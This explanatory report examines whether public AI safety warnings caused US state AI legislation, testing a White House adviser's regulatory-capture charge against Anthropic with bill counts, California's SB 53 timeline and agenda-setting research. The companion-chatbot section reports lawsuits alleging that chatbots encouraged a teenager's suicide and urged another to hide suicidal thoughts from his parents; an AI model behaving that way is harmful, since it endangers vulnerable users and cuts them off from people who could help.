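# How warnings about advanced AI affect state legislation and startup investment

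## The accusation of October 2025 and what it claims

Legislators in several US states have proposed laws that impose duties on developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, to prevent disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Researchers, campaigners and people who build these models have publicly warned that such disasters are possible. Critics say that the warnings led to the bills, that the bills hurt startups, and that the companies issuing the warnings benefit from that harm. A White House adviser made the best-known version of this accusation in October 2025.

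On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and its head of policy, published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) called today's AI a "real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He expected the technology to go further than almost anyone thought. He was also "deeply afraid", because developers were growing systems they did not fully understand and those systems had begun to write parts of the code for their successors. He urged the public to force companies like his own to publish what they know. He did not mention state bills or startups.

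David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, answered on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

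Clark replied on X that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. He also told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing," as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone.

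The quarrel arose from a law that Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed two weeks earlier, on 29 September. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) makes the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly before it passed. The White House had wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) describes the fight as being as much about state rules as federal ones: Anthropic had called the ban "too blunt", and it backed the California bill after the ban failed in Congress.

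Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that harming startups would make no sense for the company because tens of thousands of them are its customers. Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture on a podcast in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). By then he had left his post as adviser. Bose of Reuters reported in March 2026 that he was becoming co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, where he could still make recommendations on AI.

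### Four claims

Sacks's two sentences contain at least four claims, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others.

1. Safety warnings cause state bills. (A safety warning, here and below, is a public statement by an AI developer, researcher or advocate that advanced AI could cause severe harm.)
2. One company, Anthropic, is the main cause of those bills.
3. The bills harm startups.
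4. Anthropic's motive is regulatory capture, which means getting regulation made or run in the interest of the companies it is meant to restrain.

Even if warnings do lead to bills, Anthropic's share of the effect could be small, because academics, campaigners and employees of rival companies also issue warnings. Alternatively, Anthropic could be the main cause of the bills through private lobbying, while its public warnings have very little effect. The harm to startups is a separate matter, because a badly drafted law does the same harm to a small company whoever asked for it.

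The word "principally" in the accusation implies a ranking of causes, which Sacks did not offer in his post, and Gizmodo saw little evidence that Anthropic was single-handedly behind the states' AI laws. The claim that warnings lead to bills is better supported, and Clark comes close to making it himself. He said in the speech that a public conversation can bring far more drastic policy changes than one among elites, and he wanted to start a public one. He and Sacks disagree about whether the result is welcome. Amodei took a different view in August 2026, when he denied that warnings from AI leaders were the primary reason for the public's dim view of AI and blamed a "crisis of trust".

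### How a state bill becomes law

The California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill* describes the procedure in California, and other states follow broadly similar steps. Anyone can have the idea for a bill, but a legislator must introduce it. A committee then studies the bill, often hears testimony, may amend it, and votes. Most bills fail at this stage. If the committee approves the bill, the whole chamber votes on it. An ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. After one chamber passes the bill, the other repeats the process. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. A vetoed bill fails unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override the veto.

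In California, a bill's "author" is the legislator who introduces it, and its "sponsor" is often an outside group that promotes it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was SB 53's author. Its sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a log of every action on the bill, shows that it took nearly nine months from introduction to signing. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. It went through three Senate committees in the spring, and the Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. Assembly committees took it up in July and August, and members amended it several times, the last on 5 September. The Assembly passed it 59–7 on 12 September, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

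The number of bills introduced is therefore a poor guide to the number of laws a company has to obey. Any legislator can introduce a bill in an afternoon, and even a bill that passes both chambers can be vetoed. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and much broader AI safety bill, after both chambers had approved it.

### Frontier models and training computation

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, legislators have used the amount of arithmetic done in training as a stand-in. During training, computers process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Each addition or multiplication counts as one operation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025)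 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including those in any later training the developer uses to refine the model.

A developer can work out the total from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed actually achieved, and the training time. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second and that run at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and they pass California's line after about 29 days. Outsiders, who rarely know the hardware, often use a rule of thumb instead:

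operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data comes to about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the line. (For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only those.)

Few companies work at this scale. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, by Shen and Lim, plots leading models from 2020 to 2025 on an axis from 10^22 to 10^27 operations, which puts California's threshold near the top. SB 53 adds a second threshold, annual revenue above $500 million, for its heaviest duties. A smaller company that trains a model above the computation threshold must still publish a basic report on the model and notify the state of serious safety incidents, although Amodei has described the bill as exempting every company below that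 revenue. An ordinary startup that builds an app on another company's model is far below both thresholds.

### How startups raise money

A new technology company usually has little revenue and nothing to borrow against, so its founders sell part of it. In a seed round, the first substantial sale of shares, investors may be backing a few people and a prototype. If the company grows, it raises larger sums in rounds called Series A, Series B and so on. Each round sets a price for the whole company, called its valuation. For example, Lovable, which makes a tool for building software with AI, raised $400 million in its Series C at a valuation of $13.3 billion, according to Kahn's newsletter. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors bought about 3% of the company.

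Much of this money is venture capital, which specialised firms invest in young private companies for a share of ownership. The firms get their money back, if at all, when another company buys the startup or when it lists on a stock exchange. Most of these investments return little, so investors depend on a few very large successes. A law could therefore discourage them before it costs any startup money, by making a very large success look less likely.

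"Damaging the startup ecosystem" might mean fewer startups, less money for them, or the same money going to fewer companies. Two common measures are deal count, the number of investments in a period, and deal value, the total amount invested. They can move in opposite directions, especially in AI, where one round for a very large company can raise the total while seed investment falls. Anthropic, for example, was still raising private money in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion.

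### Who stands to gain

Anthropic would benefit from rules that cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic, but rules that drove its startup customers out of business would hurt it. Axios suggested that the company's regulatory efforts may also help it recruit researchers who put safety first. In the same article, Axios raised the question of hypocrisy, since Anthropic says it fears AI while raising and spending billions to advance it.

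Sacks is a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded in 2017, and lighter regulation generally benefits people who own shares in technology startups. Gizmodo points to Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors. It raised $22 million from Craft in July 2025, while Sacks was in the White House, and its announcement mentioned his government role. Sacks and Craft have said that they sold large parts of their AI and cryptocurrency holdings. Financial interests do not make either Sacks's accusation or Anthropic's warnings false.

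The other parties' interests are clearer. A staff analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), records support from labour, civil society and AI safety groups. It lists two groups that represent technology companies, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed the bill unless it was amended. OpenAI and Meta spoke approvingly of the law after it passed. A statute gives the sponsoring nonprofits a policy they believe in, and probably also attention and donors. Newsom had an interest in keeping the AI industry in California. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) reports that Bay Area companies took more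 than half of the world's venture funding for AI startups in 2024.

### Motive, effect and the counterfactual

Much of the commentary in October 2025 was about whether Anthropic meant what it said. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on years of listening to corporate spin and concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, who agreed that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried but thought the company hypocritical because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on while it builds the dangerous technology.

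If Albergotti is right, Sacks's charge about motive fails, but his charge about startups could still be true, because a sincere company can promote a law that crushes its smaller competitors. A cynical company might also push for a self-serving law and end up with one that binds only itself. Evidence about motive would include internal documents, the provisions a company asked for in private, and its behaviour when a safety rule would cost it money. Assessing the effect on startups requires funding data and compliance costs, which are what companies spend on staff, lawyers and audits to meet a legal duty. Anthropic supported the revenue threshold in SB 53, and Amodei says the company proposed an early version of it. This is one of the few facts relevant to both charges, because the threshold lightens the load on small developers, and a company bent on burdening them is unlikely to have asked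 for it.

Causation raises a different difficulty. Whether warnings caused a bill depends on what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. There is only indirect evidence, such as the order of events, the reasons legislators gave, and what happened in similar places where the warnings were weaker.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, eight months after Wiener had introduced the bill and more than three months after the Senate had passed it with no votes against. The endorsement therefore cannot have caused the bill's introduction. It may have helped in the last three weeks, with the Assembly or with Newsom, and a proponent of Sacks's view would have to argue that it was decisive there.

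It is harder to judge what would have happened if Anthropic had never said anything about risk. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had convened a group of experts on frontier models, and the bill set out to implement the recommendations in their report. A release on Wiener's California Senate website quotes the report's finding that AI companies' own reporting "reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories", and names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. So Anthropic's disclosures reached the bill's author, as did those of its competitor OpenAI, which had not endorsed the bill.

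It is hard to see how SB 53 could exist if nobody had issued safety warnings about AI. The bill addresses catastrophic risk from AI, and its opening findings refer to concern about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. But a warning cited in the legislative record may not have prompted the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its analysis of SB 1047 by quoting a June 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned about advanced AI. The letter clearly impressed the committee's staff, but Wiener had introduced the bill months before the letter appeared.

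SB 53 is also a poor guide to state AI bills in general, because it deals with the disasters that the warnings describe. But Sacks complained of a "frenzy" across the states. Legislators who write a bill about chatbots and children, for example, may have heard from worried parents and never read anything by Jack Clark.

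## What state AI bills are about and what explains them

In early 2026 Sacks said that state legislators had introduced 1,200 AI-related bills that year and complained that fifty states were going in fifty different directions. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) quotes and disputes both remarks. A safety warning can directly explain a bill only if the bill addresses the danger in the warning, so the number of such bills sets an upper limit on the direct effect.

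### From 1,136 bills to two frontier laws

The most detailed count for 2025 is *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills for paying clients. By 21 November, state legislators had introduced 1,136 AI-related bills, and 136 (12%) had been enacted. That rate is ordinary, since MultiState puts the average for state bills on all subjects below 15%.

Of the 136 laws, 110 put no duty on private companies that build AI systems (developers) or use them in their business (deployers). The largest group, 65 laws, restricts deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people. Another 19 bind only public bodies. For example, a California law requires police forces to disclose when AI has written a report. The remaining 26 require nothing of anyone. Some set up a study committee, for example, or allow tests of self-driving cars.

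That leaves 26 laws that regulate private companies, and most of them are narrow. Sixteen apply to deployers, such as health insurers that use an algorithm to refuse treatment, or food delivery apps that offer customers no human to talk to. Ten apply to developers, sometimes along with deployers. Oregon, for example, barred nonhumans from using certain nursing titles. Only one of the ten, SB 53, is a frontier safety law, meaning a law aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from frontier models.

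New York's governor signed a second frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, before the end of the year. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives final figures that are all a little higher: 1,208 bills, 144 laws, and 28 laws with duties for private companies. The two frontier safety laws are 1.4% of the 144.

Failed bills matter to Sacks's argument too, since investors may worry about a bill long before they know whether it will pass. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) sorted 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private companies. They put 2.9% under frontier and foundation models (a foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products are built) and 5.4% under "AI safety", or about 17 bills in total. If warnings caused all of these bills, warnings would account for about 1.5% of MultiState's 1,136 bills.

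### Why the trackers disagree

There is no standard definition of an AI bill, and counts vary. *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 159 AI laws for 2025, 15 more than MultiState. In September, the Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, cited 219 signed bills from another database. MultiState includes facial recognition laws and budget items for AI education. Gluck and colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, leave out bills on elections, housing, workforce training and changes to criminal law, so they count 210 bills where others find more than a thousand.

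Procedure also affects the totals. In New York, legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and MultiState counts the pair as two bills introduced but one law enacted. Subject labels vary too. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) lists 12.5% of the 1,033 bills tracked by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), or about 129, under government use. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* lists 223 bills under "public-sector governance".

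Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the "1,000+ bills" figure in 2025, when supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws were using it in Congress. He estimated from the bills and other people's analyses that about 40% were not really about AI, that about 90% of the rest imposed no specific requirements on AI developers, and that about 80% of all proposed bills never become law. Applying these percentages in turn to 1,000 bills leaves 600 about AI, 60 that bind developers, and about 12 that become law, assuming that bills binding developers pass as often as other bills. MultiState's separately compiled list has ten laws that bind developers.

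Adler's percentages are rounded judgements, and another reader might define "really about AI" differently. He also said he would be surprised if more than about 40 proposed state bills a year mattered for frontier AI development. That ceiling is an informed guess, and it is well above the 17 from Gluck and colleagues. Some readers may suspect Adler, a former safety researcher, of playing down regulation, but Dean Ball, who worked on technology policy in the Trump White House, also gave a low estimate. According to the Consumer Federation of America, Ball reckoned that only a few dozen of the 1,000 bills were substantive regulation.

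On these estimates, warnings could directly explain between 1.5% and 4% of the state AI bills introduced in 2025. They might also have indirectly influenced the others by making legislators more nervous about AI in general.

### Subjects in 2025 and 2026

Health care was the largest subject in NCSL's 2025 list, at 13.3% of bills, followed by government use and education. Among the 210 bills that could affect companies, Gluck and colleagues put 14.6% under government use, 11.7% under automated decisions, 8.8% under health and 3.8% under chatbots. Bills on automated decisions regulate software that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. No state passed a new stand-alone law of this kind in 2025, and in 2026 Colorado's legislature cut back the broad law it had passed in 2024.

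Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that NCSL had counted over 800 AI bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C. by March 2026, and Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) put the number at more than 1,500 in June. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found that fewer states had passed AI laws, with 109 new laws in 29 states by 1 July against 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025, and thought federal pressure might be part of the reason. Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, counted only 84 for almost the same period in *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026), so the trackers still disagreed.

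The mix of subjects changed more than the total. The table compares the subjects that have counts for both years. Its first chatbot entry comes from Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026).

| Subject | Laws in 2025 | Laws in first half of 2026 | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 5, of which 2 on companion chatbots | 14, on companion chatbots or similar | Future of Privacy Forum; Brennen |
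| Health insurers' use of AI | 3 | at least 6 | MultiState; Brennen |
| Data centres | 37 | 28 | Brennen |
| Frontier models | 2 | 1 (Illinois) | MultiState; Transparency Coalition |

Many of the 2026 data centre laws protect households from higher electricity bills or give regulators more say over construction. The data centre laws have little to do with how AI behaves, and Brennen counts them separately from AI laws.

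California, whose session ends later than most, added to these figures in September. Governor Newsom signed 13 laws on AI and more than a dozen on children's safety online, according to *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Blank Rome. One of the 13 requires a human to take part when an employer uses software to discipline or dismiss workers. By December, nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 had had at least one AI bill, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade association.

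### Where the companion chatbot laws came from

A companion chatbot is a program that holds a continuing conversation with its user, often as a friend or romantic partner. Companion chatbots were the most active area of state AI legislation in 2026, according to Brennen. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), which covers chatbots of all kinds, lists about 126 bills in 37 states.

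Hayden, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, traces the push to worried parents and teachers and to lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, 14, had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion service, and the chatbot allegedly encouraged him to take his own life. The complaint in the case of Adam Raine, 16, alleged that OpenAI's ChatGPT had encouraged him not to tell his parents about his suicidal thoughts.

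New York and California passed the first companion chatbot laws in 2025. New York required operators to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of self-harm, and to tell users that the chatbot is not human. California's SB 243 has similar rules. For minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures to prevent sexual content. Brennen found that most of the 2026 laws build on these two. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws by September. Nine of those states' laws will not take effect until 2027. Brennen's total is higher, probably because he includes "similar" laws.

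The two states that acted first have since gone further. California's SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") makes operators either determine users' ages or treat every user as a child, and requires independent child safety audits. New York's new law bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" features for minors, including flattery and encouragement to keep secrets, according to Blank Rome's November newsletter.

In the first half of 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar laws. Republican bills more often include strict age checks and parental oversight. Campaigners helped, and the Transparency Coalition says its experts advised legislators or testified in more than 25 states. Its chief executive, Rob Eleveld, compared chatbots with social media, where he thinks governments let companies test harmful products on children.

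That testimony is a safety warning in a loose sense, as a defender of Sacks might argue, but it concerns products already on sale and harm that families had already described in court, not a future catastrophe. The growth of chatbot bills is therefore weak evidence that warnings like Clark's affect legislation, and even weaker evidence that Anthropic is the main cause.

### What predicts a state's AI bills

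State AI bills predate the recent wave of public alarm. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examines which states passed AI laws and when. It uses NCSL's list of 181 bills from 2018 to August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. States had enacted 27 of them.

They gave each state one row of data per year. They entered 0 until the state passed its first AI law and 1 in the year it did so, then dropped the state from the data. A second version kept it in, so that later laws counted too. They then fitted a logistic regression, which relates the probability *p* that a state passes a law in a given year to a list of factors:

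log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × unemployment + *b*₂ × inflation + …

A negative *b* means the probability falls as the factor rises, with the other factors held fixed. The factors included income, education, the size of the state's economy, party control, the legislature's average ideology, and whether neighbouring states had already acted.

States were less likely to pass an AI law when unemployment or inflation was higher. The effect of unemployment was clearest at low to moderate levels and faded above about 6%. States with larger economies or full Democratic control were more likely to pass a law, but these results were significant only at the weak 10% level. The governor's party, the legislature's ideology and neighbouring states' laws made no significant difference. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid AI bills in bad economic times because voters associate AI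 with lost jobs.

That explanation may be right, but it is based on limited data. The researchers used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so the result depends on a handful of yearly values. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also interrupted legislative sessions. Some of the researchers' models of individual votes found the opposite, with legislators more likely to support AI bills when the economy was weak.

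The voting analysis covered 32 final votes. Two coders read each bill and decided whether it protected consumers, for instance against discrimination by an algorithm, or did something else, such as promote a local AI industry. On consumer protection bills, the likelihood of a yes vote was 84% for Republicans and 99.8% for Democrats. High support from both parties is unsurprising, since bills that reach a final vote usually pass. On the other bills there was no clear party difference. Across all AI bills, the coefficient on conservatism was −0.074, on an ideology scale from roughly −3 to 3.

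Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a study for the Brookings Institution, used newer data and a different method. They examined 385 bills, which they describe in one place as introduced from January 2023 to October 2025 and in another as from the 2025 session. They used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that states with many bills share. This method produces no coefficients, so they report each combination's "coverage", or how much of the outcome it accounts for.

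The researchers tested five conditions: population age, income, poverty, the governor's party, and how the state usually votes. Many bills were associated with either a younger population and a Democratic-leaning electorate (coverage between 0.50 and 0.75) or high income and a Democratic governor. New York, California and Illinois fit both combinations. States with few bills tended to lean Republican, or to have older populations and either low incomes or a Republican governor. The researchers conclude that a state needs both the means and the political will to legislate on AI.

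A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is that some legislatures introduce more bills on every subject, which the study does not adjust for. The study's party pattern also fits bills introduced better than laws passed. Of the AI bills Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025, Democrats introduced more than 75%, but Republicans introduced nearly 41% of those that became law. By July 2026, 61% of the states under full Republican control had passed an AI law that year, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

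Neither study measures safety warnings or lobbying, and their designs would have made an effect of warnings hard to detect. A speech by an AI executive reaches all fifty states in the same week, so comparing states cannot show its effect unless some legislators paid more attention than others. In the model that Parinandi and colleagues built, the time variable could have absorbed such an effect, along with everything else that changed from year to year. Lobbying does differ between states, so researchers could include it in a model of this kind.

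Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, compared the text of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. If one company had supplied a template to many legislatures, the same passages should appear in bills from many states. Kim found some common rhetoric across states, but much of the similarity came from legislators who reintroduced their own state's bills or filed duplicates in the same session. Reuse across both states and sessions was limited. This counts against a template for AI bills as a whole, but a company can influence a bill without writing any of it, and a few copied bills on frontier AI would be hard to notice among more than 600.

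Kim also found that bills were more likely to pass when they had more co-sponsors and when their sponsors were on the same political side as both the legislature and the governor. These advantages usually help bills on any subject.

An NCSL analyst said states propose so many AI bills because Congress has done so little, and compared AI with consumer privacy, where states also acted without a federal standard, PYMNTS reported. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues think the push for a federal ban on state AI laws "kick-started" several efforts in Democratic states, including New York's RAISE Act. If they are right, some of the bills Sacks objects to are partly a reaction to the federal ban he supported.

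### Whether a few laws outweigh the rest

Critics of state regulation can accept all these counts and still object, because a single California law can bind every large developer that does business there, while fifty study committees place no burden on companies. Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) takes roughly this position, arguing that the vast majority of the 2025 bills were harmless and that the concern is the small number with real substance. On that view, the 1.4% of laws that deal with frontier models might account for much of the total burden.

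The objection is valid, within limits. Bill counts measure how often legislators act, but they are a bad measure of what a law costs. The counts do refute the use of "1,200 bills" as evidence that warnings did damage. But one expensive law passed because of warnings would be enough to support a narrower version of Sacks's charge.

That version does not account well for startups, however. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small developers from its heaviest duties, and Illinois now requires audits of certain large frontier developers. Chatbot laws instead apply according to what a product does, so a five-person startup with a companion app for teenagers can face duties that a much larger software company does not. Under Adam's Law, that startup would need risk assessments, parental controls and an independent audit, with penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child for intentional violations.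 *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents startups, concentrates on chatbots, children and high-risk uses of AI.

The laws most plausibly due to warnings about catastrophe therefore apply directly to very few startups, and most of the laws that do apply to startups have other causes. Laws on frontier models could still hurt small companies indirectly, if model developers pass on their compliance costs or if investors expect the thresholds for coverage to fall.

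## How warnings reach legislators and the public

Warnings can lead to frontier safety laws only by changing what particular legislators decide to work on. Political scientists use the term "agenda-setting" for the process by which legislators come to treat an issue as needing action. Most issues never reach the agenda, because a legislature has limited time and thousands of bills.

### Kingdon's three conditions

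The best-known account of agenda-setting is by the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s and published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. He wanted to explain why an issue that government has ignored for years can suddenly become urgent. In his account, three things have to coincide. People in government must see some condition as a problem that is theirs to fix. Someone must have a workable proposal ready. The political moment must be favourable, which depends on factors such as elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Kingdon called the short period when all three are present a policy window. Malone.News, an opinion newsletter that applies the idea to AI, stresses that the proposals are often much older than the window, and that their supporters hurry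 to use it.

A safety warning bears mainly on the first condition. When a developer says that its models might soon help someone make a biological weapon, voters may start to see a technical fact as something the government should prevent. Warnings can also change the public mood if enough people hear and believe them. They seldom contain a proposal that a legislator could introduce as a bill. Clark's Berkeley speech, for example, asked the public to press AI companies for more disclosure. Draft laws come from legislators' staff, advocacy groups and lobbyists. Sometimes the people who issue warnings also propose parts of a bill, as Anthropic did with an early version of SB 53's revenue threshold, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the lobbying.

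Kingdon also thought that officials often notice a problem because of a crisis or disaster. The deaths that led to the chatbot laws are an example. A warning about something that has not happened gives a legislator less evidence of a problem, although it may affect how she interprets a later accident.

One weakness of the account is that anyone can say a window had opened once a bill has passed. But the account can be checked against dates. If a warning opened the window for a law, the decisive votes should come after the warning. The bill's introduction date matters less, since proposals may wait for years.

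### Experiments on legislators

The most direct evidence on AI comes from Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, close to the total number of state legislators. Some offices received a story about AI, some expert information, and a control group only background on the think tank. The researchers also varied whether the email presented AI as a matter of technological competition or of ethics. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because it gives favorable results.

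Schiff and Schiff then counted how many offices clicked on links to further resources, and how many registered for and attended a webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. If 100 offices in the control group had engaged, about 128 would have done so in an equally large group sent expert information, and 134 in one sent a story. They conclude that stories work as well as expertise, even on a technical subject like AI. The ethical emails did as well as the competitive ones. Offices engaged more with both stories and expert information in states with more professional legislatures (broadly, those with more staff and longer sessions) and in states with less experience of AI policy.

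The result for stories is relevant to people like Clark, whose speech was largely a story about a builder who is frightened of what he is building. It suggests that the speech's shortage of data may not have reduced the attention it received. But a click is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. It takes a second, commits the legislator to nothing, and was probably often made by an aide. The emails also went out before ChatGPT, when AI was much less familiar in state capitols, and neither of the two frames was about catastrophe.

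Adam Zelizer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, tested whether briefing legislators affects their support for bills. He explains in the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that he worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, in a southern state he does not name. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators. For each legislator, he picked four of the bills at random, handed over a one-page report on each, and talked for about 15 minutes. He then recorded who cosponsored the bills, which is a public act of support.

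For every 20 legislators he briefed, about one more cosponsored a bill. When he repeated the experiment the next year, he also tracked legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed. The effect on these office mates was about 60% as large as the effect on the legislators he briefed. So if a briefing persuades 5% of those who hear it, it also persuades about 3% of their office mates.

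These effects are small, and Zelizer chose bills that almost nobody opposes. He expects less spillover on contested subjects, where legislators already know more. Support also doesn't guarantee that a bill passes. Legislators liked one of his example bills, which would have stopped students in military training from losing part of a state scholarship because of their extra courses, but it failed because it cost money.

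In the same podcast, Christian Fong of the University of Michigan describes a study of members of Congress who joined a committee in the middle of a term. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a member's bills began to vote with that member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. They already agreed 73% of the time, so this removed a fair share of the remaining disagreement. If state legislators behave the same way, a warning that persuades a few specialists could influence the votes of colleagues who follow them. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly committee that first examines many AI bills, and she has written several herself.

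In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) surveyed state and local policy makers across the country and showed them expert findings on three policy debates. The policy makers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether it suited Republicans or Democrats. However, Lee used established findings, and experts have no established finding on the probability of an AI catastrophe. A legislator who hears one researcher put it above 10% and another call it negligible has to decide whom to believe.

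### Who gives the warning

That decision may depend on party. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff asked why state AI policy was so bipartisan at first and why that might not last. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey about AI, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. They combined the answers with four case studies of AI regulation that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022.

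The survey's response rate was about 2%. The sample resembled state legislators as a whole, except that Republicans were slightly overrepresented, but legislators who answer a survey on AI are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore it. All four case studies are about laws that passed, so they cannot show how often the same tactics failed.

Jacobson and colleagues found broad support in both parties in this early period, even for regulation they had expected to be controversial. They argue that this was because neither party "owned" the issue, legislators deferred to experts who seemed nonpartisan, and supporters could choose which existing policy area to attach a proposal to. The researchers call this last tactic subsystem shopping. For example, a rule about algorithms might do better as an insurance matter than as a criminal justice matter, because the parties already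 fight about criminal justice.

The opportunities later narrowed as AI became tied to issues on which the parties had fixed positions, lobbying became better organised, and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones. Jacobson and colleagues also argue that the messenger matters, because credible academics can keep both parties on board while technology executives or civil rights groups may provoke one of them.

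If that argument is right, the same warning could help a bill when it comes from a university and hurt it when it comes from Anthropic. Sacks's attack might have had this effect by teaching Republican legislators to see warnings of catastrophic risk as one company's sales pitch. The study does not test this, because its evidence ends in 2022, before most of these warnings. SB 53 passed easily in California in 2025, so any such effect there was too weak to threaten the bill.

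### What the public takes from warnings

Warnings might also reach legislators through voters. Some academics have worried that talk of extinction would crowd out concern about harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms, or about its benefits.

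People who read the headlines that warned of catastrophe became more concerned about it, at least immediately afterwards, but no less concerned about present harms. Across the experiments, people worried more about present harms than about extinction. If voters' concerns influence legislators, most of the pressure should therefore be for laws about harms people can already see. The large number of chatbot laws in 2026 is consistent with that.

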